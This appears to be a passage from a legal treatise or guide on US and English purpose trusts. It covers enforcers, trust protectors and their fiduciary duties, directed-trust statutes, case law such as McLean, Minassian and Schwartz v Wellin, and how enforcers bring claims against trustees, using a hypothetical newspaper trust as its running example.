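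The family has long put the environment ahead of its own wealth, so enforcement may not become an issue for years. Fifty by Fifty (2022) asked who could enforce the purpose if the family trustees died, lost interest or clashed with the company's managers. The protector is part of the answer, and by then may be the only person with authority to act who has no tie to the family.

Neither company has announced a case in which an enforcer took anyone to court, and OGC's report for the end of 2022 mentions no grievance. Both trusts are young, and their first leaders believed in them. The lack of reported disputes in the first decade is encouraging, but it doesn't show how an enforcer would deal with trustees who no longer care about the trust's purpose.

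### Asking a court to appoint an enforcer

When the trust document names no enforcer, or the last one has gone, someone has to ask a court to appoint one. The American rule on who may ask has changed. Gary traces it to the Uniform Probate Code, an earlier model statute, which after corrections in 1993 let a court name an enforcer on application "by an individual". Read literally, that meant any individual. For animal trusts, section 408 of the UTC narrowed this to people with an interest in the animal's welfare and also let them ask for an enforcer's removal, but section 409 left out the rule on who may apply.

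The drafters' comments on section 408 explain that the idea comes from guardianship law, under which a person interested in the welfare of an incapacitated adult can petition on that adult's behalf. They add that the court's appointee should also have shown an interest in the animal's welfare. A judge choosing between the dog's vet and the owner's nephew, who will inherit whatever the dog does not need, should therefore prefer the vet. By analogy, a judge appointing an enforcer for the newspaper trust might look for an experienced journalist or a press-freedom group. Courts depend on the candidates the parties propose, so a petitioner improves her chances by bringing a willing nominee with no stake in the company.

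Reported decisions appointing an enforcer for an animal trust are very hard to find, even though such trusts are common and the statute provides for petitions. The best-known American case was about the size of the fund. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left millions of dollars in trust for her dog, Trouble, and a court cut the fund to $2 million. The excess went to a charitable trust that was entitled to the rest of her estate. The prospect of such a large gain gives people a reason to go to court, but nobody has a similar financial incentive to act when a dog is neglected.

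Local courts may routinely appoint enforcers without publishing an opinion, and most people who agree to care for a friend's dog probably do care for it. But there is too little evidence to say how quickly courts act, how often they reject a petitioner, or whether their appointees do a good job.

The rule for animals also has an advantage that would not carry over to a company, because a neighbour can see that a dog is thin but not that two trustees have stopped voting a share. A neighbour who goes to court will usually have to pay her own lawyer at first. Section 1004 of the UTC allows the court to charge her costs to the trust or to another party, but a single contested hearing could use up a small pet trust's food money for a year, and the newspaper trust has no cash.

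ORS 130.193 provides that "the court shall name" an enforcer whenever nobody is serving, but it does not require anyone to report the vacancy. A stewardship committee member could probably bring it to a judge's attention, because the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill 2598* (2019) added committee members to the "interested persons" listed in another section of the state's trust code. However, the committee may be content without an enforcer.

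The founder can solve the problem by having the trust document require the enforcer to write to a press-freedom charity every January, confirming that the enforcer is still in office and has reviewed the trustees' votes. The charity could notice a missing letter without any expertise in trust law, and the document would give it an express right to ask the court for a new enforcer, at the trust's expense, if no letter arrived by March.

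### Who enforces the enforcer?

The statutes settle whether naming an enforcer is enough to make a purpose trust valid, which English lawyers still debate. David Hayton, an English trusts scholar, argued in 2001 that it can be enough even without legislation. In his view, a trust exists when somebody can make the trustee account to a court for his use of the property. An enforcer with a right to sue would be the "somebody" whom Sir William Grant found missing in Morice v Bishop of Durham. The example of charitable trusts supports Hayton's argument, because the attorney general can sue their trustees despite gaining nothing personally.

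In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) similarly argues that the beneficiary principle was always a means of enforcement, ensuring that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If she is right, a law that provides another reliable monitor serves the rule's purpose even though it departs from its wording.

Paul Matthews, another English trusts scholar, objected that an obligation needs a matching right, and that the enforcer has no real right of her own. If the trustees sell the newspaper share for half its value, she is no poorer, and she could abandon the claim without giving up anything that belonged to her. Matthews also stressed that a beneficiary's interest is a kind of property. If all the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust are adults and agree, they can usually end it and take what the trustee holds. Nobody can do that in a purpose trust, so the property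 may stay out of anyone's ownership for as long as the law allows.

One reply to Matthews is that the law often lets people sue for others, as when a guardian sues for a child. Matthews's side can answer that a child, unlike a purpose, can later sue a guardian who neglects the claim. Charity is a better comparison for Hayton, because nobody owns the benefit of a charitable trust either, and courts have enforced such trusts for centuries. But a charity's trustees face a public official whose office continues when its holder leaves, while the newspaper's trustees may face one retired editor. Hayton makes a strong case that a purpose trust can be valid, though Matthews's point about how easily enforcement can lapse is also strong. A founder in England still cannot safely rely on Hayton's argument.

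Legislation makes the trust valid but doesn't fully answer the objection about a lazy enforcer. A JD Supra article on how anyone would enforce Patagonia's trust concludes that the UTC has no good answer to the question of whom an enforcer owes her duties to if she is a fiduciary. There is no beneficiary, and she can hardly owe them to the trustees she is supposed to watch.

Oregon's statute refers to a fiduciary duty that the committee, the enforcer or the trustee "owes to the trust", which suggests that any compensation from a negligent enforcer should go into the trust fund. But a trust is not normally a legal person that can hire a lawyer, so someone else has to bring the claim, most likely another enforcer, the trustee or a committee member. If there is only one enforcer, and the trustee and committee members are content for her to do nothing, the duty has no practical effect.

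If a second enforcer is added to watch the first, the second also needs watching. It is more useful to give an outsider the single right to ask a court to replace an enforcer who has stopped doing the job, roughly as Delaware does by default. A careless beneficiary of an ordinary trust may also let a trustee steal from her, but she has a reason to start watching the trustee that an enforcer lacks, because the money she loses is her own.

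### Signs that enforcement has failed

Someone judging an existing trust can look for signs of trouble in its terms and in what its officers do. The signs below are reasons to ask questions, and an honest trust may show one or two of them.

| Failure | Sign in the trust document | Sign in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer is a friend of the trustees | The trustees, or the committee that directs them, can choose or dismiss her | She approves every request within a day and has never asked for a document |
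| The office is empty | It names one person and no successor | Nobody at the company can say who the enforcer is |
| There is no money | Her fee depends on the board's yearly decision, and there is no litigation reserve | She has doubts about a transaction but has never consulted a lawyer |
| There are no reports | It excuses the trustees from reporting, or requires only financial accounts | She learns how the trustees voted from the newspaper |

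An enforcer who has never sued may be idle or may have had no reason to sue, and her correspondence usually shows which. If the newspaper's enforcer asked the trustees in 2031 why they had backed a director with ties to a political party, received an answer and checked it, she was doing her job without going to court.

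## Giving a trust protector powers and deciding what duties come with them

A trust protector can act against the newspaper's trustees without going to court, which an enforcer normally cannot do. But the founder has to choose the protector's powers carefully, because most can be used without prior review and some could end the purpose.

### What each power can do to a purpose

Trust documents commonly give protectors some or all of the powers below. Each could help or harm the newspaper's independence.

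| Power | How it could protect the newspaper | How it could harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and appoint trustees | She replaces trustees who never vote the share | She installs trustees who want to sell it |
| Veto trustees' decisions | She blocks a sale to a party donor | She blocks a vote to remove directors loyal to the donor |
| Amend the trust document | She corrects a definition that a new kind of party funding has made useless | She rewrites the purpose or abolishes the enforcer's office |
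| Change the governing law | She moves the trust out of a state that has begun to restrict purpose trusts | She moves it to a place where the enforcer cannot sue |
| Direct how the trustees vote | She makes idle trustees use the share | She chooses the board herself, for her own reasons |

The powers to remove trustees and to veto their decisions do the least lasting damage. A later protector or a court can replace a bad trustee, provided he has not yet sold the share. But an amendment can leave a court with nothing to enforce. If the protector changes "independent of political parties" to "commercially successful", trustees who sell to the donor at a good price have complied with the terms. A change of governing law can do as much harm without changing the purpose clause, since under English law, for instance, the trust would probably be void.

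Section 3313 of the Delaware Code lists, as an example of a protector's powers, amending the document for tax reasons or for "the efficient administration of the trust". The founder could start with that narrower power. She should still forbid the protector to change the purpose, the enforcer's rights or the protector's own powers, since a protector might otherwise remove the duty to send reports to the enforcer on the ground that it is inefficient.

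A trust document can grant the power to direct votes without mentioning voting. Under section 3313, authority over "investment decisions" includes voting rights in the trust's investments, even in companies that are not publicly traded, unless the document provides otherwise. An adviser with this authority controls a portfolio in a family trust, but in the newspaper trust she would control the board. A protector with that much power is close to being the trustee, as the committee at Organically Grown Company is, whereas Patagonia's protector reportedly monitors and enforces.

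### When a power is fiduciary

A protector without a fiduciary duty could refuse to remove an idle trustee because he is her cousin, and the enforcer would struggle to show that she had broken any rule.

Deciding what duties a protector owes starts with the trust document. Some documents are clear, such as a Missouri trust that gave its protector authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but excused him from liability for anything he did in good faith. Others are harder to interpret, such as a South Dakota trust that gave its protector "sole and absolute discretion" and said he was "not required to exercise any power". The second phrase relieves him of a duty to act, but the first doesn't settle whether he must be loyal when he does act. Trustees often have absolute discretion too, and courts still correct them when they use it dishonestly or arbitrarily.

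If the trust document doesn't specify the protector's duties, the state's statute may, and states differ. In Delaware, a person with authority to direct, approve or disapprove a trustee's decisions is a fiduciary unless the document provides otherwise. Texas gives settlors less freedom. According to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2025* (2025), a Texas protector may act in a nonfiduciary capacity if her only power is to remove and appoint trustees and other officers, and she doesn't use it to appoint herself. Missouri regulates the scope of the office more than its duties. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Powers to direct* (2021), a protector has the powers "expressly granted" in the document, and the settlor cannot hold the office. *Fiduciary Liability and Directed Trusts* (2022), a law journal article comparing the states, puts those where the law is unsettled under a separate heading. A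 founder in one of these states who doesn't specify the protector's duties may later have to pay for a dispute about them between her trustees and protector.

### The Uniform Directed Trust Act

Many states have replaced their older rules with the *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2017). The Act defines a "trust director" as anyone who holds a power of direction over a trust while not serving as its trustee. A person with such a power is a trust director whether she is called a protector, an adviser or a committee member.

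The central rule is that a trust director has "the same fiduciary duty and liability" as a trustee in a like position, in the wording of the Maine Legislature's *Duty and liability of trust director*. A director who holds a power alone has the duty of a sole trustee, and one who shares it has the duty of a co-trustee. The rule covers failing to use a power as well as using it. If the newspaper's protector alone can direct how the share is voted, and she gives no direction at five annual meetings, she is as much at fault as a trustee who did the same.

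The founder can reduce the protector's duty only as far as she could reduce a trustee's. For example, she could not free someone to act in bad faith by giving them a trustee's job and calling them a protector. The Nebraska Revised Statutes (2020) include this limit and also let the trust's terms add duties.

Since the director carries a trustee's duty, the trustee who follows her directions has a lighter duty under the Act. The Utah Code's *Duty and liability of directed trustee* (2025) requires him to take reasonable action to comply and protects him from liability for doing so. He must not comply, however, if that would be wilful misconduct on his part. If the protector directs the trustees to vote for a candidate who, unknown to them, is on a political party's payroll, and they vote as directed, the enforcer's claim is against the protector. If they knew that the party had bribed the protector,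 they should have refused. A trustee who is unsure can ask a court for instructions.

By default, a trustee and a director have no duty to monitor each other. Colorado enacted these rules under the heading "No duty to monitor, inform, or advise", according to the contents list beside the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Duty and liability of trust director*. The beneficiaries of a family trust can watch both, but in a purpose trust this is left entirely to the enforcer unless the document says otherwise. The Act counts a director's violation of duty as a "breach of trust", so an enforcer who can sue over breaches of trust should be able to sue the protector as well as the trustees.

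The Act also has a large exclusion for powers to appoint or remove a trustee. A protector who has only that power is therefore not a trust director, and her duties depend on the trust document and the general law. A founder who reads only the Act's main rule may think the protector has a trustee's duties, when the protector may have none.

### How Delaware differs

Section 3313 of the Delaware Code, like the uniform Act, protects trustees who follow directions. They are liable only for wilful misconduct, which Delaware defines narrowly, and they need not monitor the adviser or warn anyone that they would have decided differently. The section treats a protector as an adviser. Anyone who accepts the role submits to the Delaware courts on matters concerning the trust, which helps an enforcer sue a protector who lives abroad.

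Delaware differs in letting a settlor make the protector a nonfiduciary. Suppose the founder does so and gives the protector the power to direct votes. The protector carelessly backs the party's candidate, and the trustees vote as she tells them. The trustees are not liable because they did nothing intentionally wrong, and the protector is not liable because she had no fiduciary duty to be careful. The newspaper has a compromised board, and the enforcer has nobody to sue for it. Under the uniform Act, the protector would have owed a trustee's duty of care, except to the extent that the document had lawfully reduced it.

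A settlor can have good reasons to appoint a nonfiduciary protector. A retired editor may refuse the job if she could lose her house over a mistake, and some tax plans depend on a power being personal to its holder. But an indemnity or an insurance policy would address the editor's fear with less harm to the purpose than freeing her from fiduciary duties.

Delaware sets a slightly stricter standard for a trustee who needs a protector's consent than for one who follows her orders. If she objects, or fails to answer after he has asked for her consent, he is not liable for the resulting loss unless he was guilty of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Trustees who want to vote out the party's directors would not have this protection if they never asked the protector for consent.

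Section 3313 is less clear about a power to remove trustees. It lists removal among the powers a protector may hold, but its default rule on fiduciary status covers authority to "direct, consent to or disapprove" a fiduciary's decisions, and removing a trustee is not obviously any of these. A drafter can avoid the argument by stating in the trust document that the protector holds every power as a fiduciary.

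### The protector who ignored a warning

The best-known American case on a protector's duties began with a car accident in 1996 that left Robert McLean a quadriplegic. His lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, won a large settlement, which went into a trust meant to supplement McLean's government benefits. The trust document made Ponder the protector, with the power to remove trustees, appoint their successors and choose his own replacement.

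When the original trustees resigned in 1999, Ponder appointed Patrick Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. They had referred clients to Ponder for years, and he had shared some of the resulting fees with Davis and the firm. According to the later lawsuit, Robert and his attorney told Ponder in the summer of 2000 that these trustees were misspending the money. Ponder did not remove them. A year later Davis resigned as trustee, and Ponder resigned after choosing Davis's successor and the next protector.

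Robert's mother, Linda, eventually became trustee and sued her predecessors and the protectors. The trial judge dismissed the claim against Ponder, but the Missouri Court of Appeals revived it in *Robert T. McLean v. Patrick Davis* (2009). The court had never before considered what a protector must do. It found a genuine dispute over whether Ponder had breached a fiduciary duty, and told the trial court to work out what duties he owed and to whom.

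In 2011 the trial judge decided that Ponder had "no obligation to monitor" the trustees, because the document gave him power to remove them but not to supervise them. The case went to a jury trial, but the judge ended it in Ponder's favour after hearing Linda's evidence. In October 2013 the appeal court upheld that result in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Ponder*. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the main reason was that Linda had not connected Ponder's inaction to any particular loss.

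The case is weak support for the idea that a protector can ignore a warning. Midpage describes an exception to the rule against monitoring where the protector knows of conduct that threatens the trust's purposes, and Ponder won on the evidence about money. That ground should worry the newspaper founder more than the ruling on monitoring. The McLean trust's bank balance fell, but if the founder's trustees leave the share unvoted and the protector does nothing, the share may be worth as much as before, or more if the paper's new political allies buy advertising, so an enforcer who has to prove a financial loss will probably fail.

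The founder should therefore give the protector specific duties and provide a remedy that doesn't depend on damages. The document could require the protector to investigate any written complaint from the enforcer or a member of staff, and to give reasons within sixty days if she decides not to remove a trustee. If the protector misses the deadline, the enforcer could ask a court to replace her. This clause would have been awkward for Ponder, who had reason not to quarrel with lawyers who sent him clients.

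### Protectors who change the rules during a dispute

Zaven Minassian left a trust in Florida that supported his wife, Paula, for life and then passed whatever remained to his children. He died in 2010, and the children sued Paula as trustee, demanding accounts and alleging she had broken her duties. They later claimed she had lost trust money gambling. Paula replied that they were not beneficiaries, because their shares would arise only in new trusts after her death. The judge found the trust document unclear and let the case continue.

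Paula then used a clause in the document to appoint the lawyer who had drafted it as protector, and he amended it to match her side of the argument. The trial judge struck out the changes. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal restored them in *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian* (2014), because the document was ambiguous and Minassian had authorised a protector to correct ambiguities. The protector was also the main witness to what Minassian had intended. He had met Minassian once in person and spoken to him once by telephone.

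The amendment helped Paula less than it first seemed to. Four years later, in *Rebecca Rachins and Richard Minassian v. Paula M. Minassian* (2018), the same court, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, held that the children could sue. They were qualified beneficiaries under Florida's statute because they would receive any money left when Paula died, even if it passed through a new trust first.

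The enforcer of a purpose trust has no share of the property, so her standing to sue usually depends on the clause that appoints her. A protector with a broad power to amend the trust could delete that clause. The founder can prevent a repeat of the Minassian manoeuvre by barring the trustees from choosing the protector and by suspending the power to amend while any claim against a trustee is pending.

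A power to add beneficiaries is even riskier. In 2012 Suzanne Ron created a trust in Texas for her three children, with her husband, Avi, as trustee and Gary Stein as protector. Stein could add "any descendant of my husband's parents", a class that included Avi. After the couple divorced, Suzanne alleged that Stein had made Avi a beneficiary to help him move about $1.3 million of the couple's shared property into the trust. In *Suzanne S. Ron v. Avishai Ron* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her claims against Stein. The trust document made him a fiduciary, but he owed her no fiduciary duty because she was not a beneficiary and had no other interest in the trust. The opinion is unpublished and has limited force as precedent, but other judges would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

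In the newspaper trust, the same power would let a protector add the party donor as a beneficiary and then approve a transfer of the share to him. A court might stop the protector by applying the rule from the Wang litigation that a trustee must use a power for the purpose for which the settlor gave it. The founder could avoid the problem more simply by leaving the power out. She may be unable to sue a disloyal protector herself unless a statute or the trust document gives her that right.

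### A power to remove is not a right to sue

Keith Wellin, a wealthy investor, set up a trust in 2009 with his three children as both trustees and beneficiaries. On 20 November 2013 he appointed a lawyer, Lester Schwartz, as its protector. The same day, Schwartz replaced the trust's corporate trustee and amended its terms. One new clause gave him power to represent the trust in any litigation that involved a trustee personally. Another clause changed the procedure for removing the protector, according to a later order in *Schwartz v. Wellin*.

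In December the children liquidated a partnership through which the trust held 896 Berkshire Hathaway shares. They set aside about $50 million to repay a debt to their father and divided the remaining $95 million among themselves. They said this avoided a $40 million tax bill. The new corporate trustee had resigned the day before the sale. Schwartz sued the children for breach of fiduciary duty, arguing that the trust was also meant to provide for Wellin's grandchildren.

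In *Schwartz v. Wellin et al* (2014), Judge David Norton of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina dismissed Schwartz from the case. American procedural rules require the "real party in interest" to bring a claim. South Dakota law, which governed the trust, lists the people who may sue for others, and that list includes trustees but not protectors. Schwartz had suffered no injury of his own. He relied on the clause he had written, but the judge held that private parties cannot decide who counts as a real party in interest.

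The judge also ruled at first that the clause was invalid because the original document let a protector reduce his powers but not expand them. In December 2014 the South Carolina federal court withdrew that part of the decision as unnecessary but kept the ruling on standing. By then a trustee, Larry McDevitt, had taken over as plaintiff.

Schwartz had real power over the trust and had already removed one trustee, but that power did not give him a right to sue. The founder should therefore expressly grant both the power and the right to sue. The *Schwartz* ruling suggests that even this may not be enough if the right to sue rests only on the trust document. Federal and South Dakota rules both allow a claim by "a party authorized by statute", which helps purpose trusts because most modern statutes authorise someone to enforce them. The safest course is to appoint the protector as an enforcer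 under the relevant section as well. A Wyoming protector can already sue under the state's statute, published on FindLaw, so she has a good answer to the objection that defeated Schwartz.

A Delaware founder who gives the protector a right to sue must also check that no other clause takes it away. If another clause gives the enforcer exclusive standing, the trustees will rely on that clause to argue that the protector cannot sue.

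The uniform Act may help protectors who have more than a power of removal. It lets a director exercise "further powers" appropriate to her main ones, and its official comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its bill, give bringing a lawsuit as an example. A protector could therefore sue if the trustees ignored her veto. She would have a weaker basis for suing trustees who fail to vote, because that failure doesn't involve her veto.

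A protector without standing to sue can sometimes remove an idle trustee and appoint a diligent one, who can then sue the old trustee, as Linda McLean sued her predecessors. This takes longer than suing directly, and it fails if no competent person wants to begin a trusteeship with a lawsuit.

### May a protector veto a decision just because she disagrees?

Suppose the newspaper trustees want to elect a new chair who once worked as a government minister's press secretary. They have interviewed her, checked that she has left the party and recorded their reasons. The protector, whose consent they need, thinks she is a bad choice. Reasonable trustees could decide either way.

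On the narrow view of a protector's role, she must consent unless the trustees acted improperly, for example by ignoring the candidate's past or hiding a friendship with the candidate. On the wide view, the protector judges for herself what serves the trust's purpose and can refuse because she disagrees with the trustees.

Courts in Jersey and Bermuda reached opposite conclusions about the protector's role in 2021. In *Piedmont*, Jersey's Royal Court took the wide view. It held that a protector must decide for himself whether a proposal is in the beneficiaries' interests, so he may refuse one that a reasonable trustee could have made. In *X Trusts*, which concerned a group of very large family trusts, Assistant Justice Kawaley of Bermuda took the narrow view. Bermuda's Court of Appeal agreed with him in 2023.

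The Privy Council then ruled on the dispute in March 2026. It rejected any settled legal meaning for "protector", so neither view can now rest on the title alone. A judge has to start with what the document lets this protector do and why the settlor required her consent. The ruling binds Bermuda's courts. Judges in Jersey will take it seriously, but an American judge would treat it only as a persuasive foreign opinion.

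The main argument for the narrow view is that the settlor chose trustees to run the trust. If the protector can reconsider every decision, the trust has two sets of decision-makers and no way to settle their disagreements. The usual reply is that a protector who may object only to impropriety adds little, because a court can already overturn an improper decision. She can, however, stop an improper decision before it takes effect, without the cost of a lawsuit. But if the settlor wrote that the trustees need the protector's "consent", that word ordinarily includes the freedom to refuse.

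Whether the protector of a purpose trust should have a free veto depends on the decision. Selling the share is irreversible, and there is no beneficiary to object, so a second independent judgment is worth the risk of deadlock. Board elections happen every year, and a protector who could reject any candidate she disliked would soon control the newspaper. The founder could give the protector a free veto over a sale, an amendment or a change of governing law, but let her block the trustees' vote in a board election only if they acted improperly or the result would clearly defeat the purpose. The founder should also say what happens if the trustees and protector cannot agree, for example by letting either side ask a court to decide.

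### When the protector speaks for the settlor

A protector may use her powers actively and still not be independent. *SEC v. Wyly*, a 2014 case in a federal court in New York, concerned trusts that the Texas businessmen Sam and Charles Wyly had set up in the Isle of Man. Professional trustees there formally controlled the investments, which included shares in companies on whose boards the brothers sat. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the brothers used the trusts to conceal their ownership and trading.

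The trusts' protectors were people who worked for the Wylys, including the family's lawyer. They passed on the brothers' investment wishes as "recommendations", which the trustees routinely followed. The protectors could also replace the trustees, which gave the trustees a good reason to comply. A jury found the brothers liable for securities fraud in May 2014. In deciding what they should pay, Judge Shira Scheindlin concluded that they had kept enough control, through the protectors, for tax law to treat the trusts' income as their own.

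The judge looked at how people had behaved over many years, and the trustees' formal independence did not save the arrangement. Someone assessing a purpose trust can do the same on a smaller scale. If the newspaper's protector is the founder's personal lawyer, and the lawyer's letters to the trustees always follow a telephone call from the founder, then the founder still controls the share. This may not trouble anyone while the founder cares about independence. It becomes serious when she changes her mind, because the trustees will hear her new wishes from a protector who can dismiss them.

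A protector can properly ask the founder what she meant by a word in the document. The founder can keep that conversation within limits by requiring the protector to record it and send the note to the enforcer. She should also choose a protector who does not depend on her for work, and give up the right to dismiss the protector at will.

### Whom does the protector owe a duty to?

A protector of a family trust who acts as a fiduciary owes her duty mainly to the beneficiaries, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries. In *Ron*, the Fifth Circuit suggested that Stein's obligations ran at most "to the trust itself and to the Trustee". Under that approach, the newspaper trust's trustees would hold the claim against the protector, who is supposed to oversee them. If she approved a sale to the trustees' friend, they would be unlikely to sue her.

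The rule for charitable trusts in the Texas Legislature's *Property Code* is a better model. It presumes that someone with a power to direct such a trust must use that power in good faith, to serve the trust's purposes and its beneficiaries. The uniform Act has a similar effect for private purposes, because a director has the same duty as a trustee in a like position, and the trustee of a purpose trust must carry out its purpose. The protector must therefore ask what will keep the newspaper independent, even if the founder, the trustees or the staff would prefer something else.

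This settles what the protector must do, but someone, most obviously the enforcer, still needs the right to enforce those duties. The document should provide that the protector is a fiduciary for the purpose, that the enforcer can sue both her and the trustees, and that she must tell the enforcer whenever she uses a power or refuses a request to use one. Without the last requirement, the enforcer may never learn that a trustee asked for consent to vote out the party's directors and the protector refused.

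If one person holds both offices, the founder needs someone else to watch that person, and the trustees are most likely to see a suspicious direction. Unless the trust document says otherwise, Delaware law relieves them of any duty to warn anyone about it. The founder could require them to send a press-freedom charity a copy of any direction they believe conflicts with the purpose, at least a week before they carry it out. The founder could also give the charity the right to ask the Court of Chancery to stop them.

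## Bringing a claim against the trustees

Suppose a reporter tells the newspaper trust's enforcer that party officials now read election stories before the paper prints them. The directors allow it, and the reporter has heard that the trustees did not vote the share at the last three annual meetings. The enforcer suspects a breach of trust but has no documents, and she needs them to decide what to accuse the trustees of. Once she has them, she may have only a year to sue.

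### Getting the records

Section 813 of the *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000) requires trustees to tell qualified beneficiaries the facts they need to protect their interests, and an enforcer has the same rights as a qualified beneficiary. Trustees must also answer requests for information promptly unless that would be unreasonable. According to the drafters' comments, a beneficiary should be able to judge for herself what is relevant. The enforcer can therefore ask for the notices of the three meetings, the trustees' votes, the minutes of their own discussions, and their letters to the company and the party about the board. Because trustees must keep adequate records, a reply that they have no minutes is some evidence that they never discussed how to vote.

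Trustees may also have to give notice before they sell an interest in a closely held business, or anything else that is hard to value or replace. A special voting share fits that description. But the comments let trustees withhold notice if disclosure would drive away the only serious buyer. Trustees who want to sell to a party donor will probably claim that he is the only serious buyer.

The enforcer may want to see the legal advice the trustees received. In 1976 a Delaware judge held that when a trustee takes legal advice for a trust, the real clients are the beneficiaries. The highest courts of California and Texas later rejected that view. Under section 3333 of the Delaware Code, trustees now keep the right to confidentiality for advice on an actual or likely claim, even if they pay for it with trust money.

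Delaware's section on purpose trusts gives an enforcer no express right to documents, but section 3317 may largely make up for this. Everyone who holds an office in a trust must, on request, keep the other officeholders reasonably informed about their work, as far as the others need the information to do their own. However, someone who asks for and receives such information has no duty to monitor the person who supplied it. An enforcer who read the trustees' reports for years and did nothing could rely on that rule, unless the founder had given the enforcer an express duty to monitor.

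A trust's terms can remove much of the trustees' duty to give information. Under the Utah Code's *Duty to inform and report* (2025), they can remove even the duty to answer a request for information, which the model code protects. Delaware gives settlors similar freedom. An enforcer without a right to information can still ask a judge to order the trustees to account for what they have done, but the trustees would ask the judge to dismiss a claim based on little more than a news story.

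### Choosing the claim

Misuse of property is usually the easiest breach to prove. If the trustees sold the share to a friend for half its value, or spent the trust's cash on themselves, a valuation or a bank statement will show it.

A claim based on a conflict of interest can be almost as easy, because the enforcer doesn't have to show that the trustee decided badly. The duty of loyalty in the Utah Code's *Duties and Power of Trustee* (2025), which follows the UTC, requires a trustee to act "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". In a purpose trust, that presumably means solely for the purpose. A trustee must also hand over any profit he makes from administering the trust, even without a breach. If the donor paid one trustee a $50,000 "consulting fee" for his help with a board election, the enforcer can claim the money for the trust without proving that the payment changed the trustee's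 vote.

The claim against idle trustees is failure to act. According to the Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code* (2005), the UTC defines a trustee's "action" to include a failure to act, and trustees must administer a trust "expeditiously and in good faith". Morris Nichols notes that Delaware's rule protecting outvoted trustees does not excuse a trustee who takes no part in running the trust or makes no attempt to prevent a breach, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The records are important evidence of whether the trustees made a decision. Trustees who ignored three annual meetings made no decision for a court to respect, but if they met, discussed the candidates and chose to abstain, the enforcer has to show what was wrong with that decision.

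The hardest claim to prove is that the trustees used a power for an improper purpose, as the Wang trustee did. A vote to keep the newspaper's chair looks the same whether the trustees admire her work or want a job for someone's son. The enforcer needs evidence of motive, such as an email about the job, and the trustees are unlikely to volunteer it.

Trustees may also raise the technical defence that they cannot commit a breach of trust because a purpose trust has no beneficiary. Both the UTC and the Delaware Code's *Liability of Trustees and Rights of Persons Dealing With Trustee* define a breach of trust as the violation of a duty owed "to a beneficiary". According to the UTC's comments, however, an enforcer can sue for a breach of trust. The Delaware statute has no such comment, but a judge is unlikely to accept an argument that would leave Delaware's enforcers unable to sue for any breach.

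### How courts review the trustees' discretion

Many trust documents give trustees "absolute" or "uncontrolled" discretion. Section 814 of the UTC, which Kansas has enacted (Kansas Legislature, *Discretionary powers*, 2021), requires trustees to use even this discretion in good faith and in accordance with the trust's terms and purposes. Under section 87 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a court interferes with a discretionary decision only to prevent an abuse. Delaware has a similar rule but ties it to section 187 of the older Restatement (Second).

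Suppose the newspaper trustees have to fill a board seat, and the candidates are an experienced editor and a banker who has given small sums to a political party. They interview both, discuss the donations and choose the banker because the paper is short of money. Even if the enforcer and the judge both think this is a serious mistake, the enforcer will lose if the trustees were honest, considered the relevant facts and had a reason connected to the paper's independence, such as avoiding a rescue by a richer partisan owner. She has a much better case if they never asked about the donations, or if the banker had lent money to one of the trustees.

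This restraint keeps judges from running the newspaper, but it also prevents an enforcer from using the courts to correct the trustees' poor judgment, even when she turns out to be right.

### Narrow and broad purposes

Under the comments to section 187, a judge considers the trustees' motives, any conflict of interest, and whether there is a definite external standard for judging their conduct. A trust with a broad purpose may lack the standard that a narrow purpose supplies.

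Suppose the only purpose of a trust that controls an Oregon company is to "keep the headquarters in Eugene". The directors move the head office to Portland, and the trustees re-elect them all without objecting. The enforcer can prove the move with a lease and the re-election with the minutes. The trustees might reply that a few senior managers still work in Eugene, or that the company would have failed if it had stayed. A judge can test both replies with ordinary evidence.

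Suppose a trust controls an AI company to "benefit humanity". The directors decide to release a powerful model after two months of safety tests instead of six, and the trustees re-elect them. The enforcer's expert testifies that the release endangered the public. The trustees' expert replies that doctors needed the model and that a less careful competitor was about to release its own. Both experts may be sincere. The judge has no measure of humanity's benefit that would show whether the trustees were right, so she will probably defer to them as long as they considered the question honestly.

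An enforcer can still prove some breaches of the broad purpose, for example if the trustees took money from the company, never met, or backed a plan that no honest person could connect with helping humanity. But an enforcer who only disagrees with the trustees about the risks will probably lose.

A founder could respond by writing a narrow purpose, such as keeping the company in Eugene, but in forty years the company may have good reasons to leave. A better solution is to keep the purpose broad and add duties that a court can check. The trust document could require the trustees to vote at every board election, to read an independent safety report first, and to record their reasons. A judge could then find that the trustees hadn't read the report without having to decide what benefits humanity. The trustees could still read it and vote badly, so these duties guard against neglect more reliably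 than against poor judgment.

### Clauses that excuse trustees

Trustees often ask for a clause that excuses them from liability for mistakes. The Court of Appeal decided the leading English case, *Armitage v Nurse*, in 1997. The settlement in that case made trustees liable for a loss only if it came from their "own actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett held that such a clause protects even a grossly negligent trustee. It protects him, in words quoted in Mondaq's *recent developments in the law relating to trustee exoneration clauses*, "no matter how indolent, imprudent, lacking in diligence, negligent or wilful" he was, provided he was not dishonest. But no clause can remove the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, which Millett called the "irreducible core" of a trust.

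Section 1008 of the UTC limits clauses that excuse trustees from liability. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Exculpation of trustee*, a clause cannot excuse a breach committed in bad faith or "with reckless indifference to the purposes of the trust". The reference to purposes helps an enforcer, who has no beneficiary's interests to point to. A clause that the trustee drafted may also be invalid unless he proves that he adequately explained it to the settlor. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Uses of Exculpatory Clauses in Wills and Trusts* believes that most people who draft these clauses hardly ever discuss them with their clients, so this requirement could matter often.

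Delaware allows a clause that excuses trustees for anything short of wilful misconduct, even recklessness. The table assumes that the newspaper's trust document contains the widest such clause each law allows.

| What the trustee did | English rule | UTC | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot one annual meeting | Excused | Excused | Excused |
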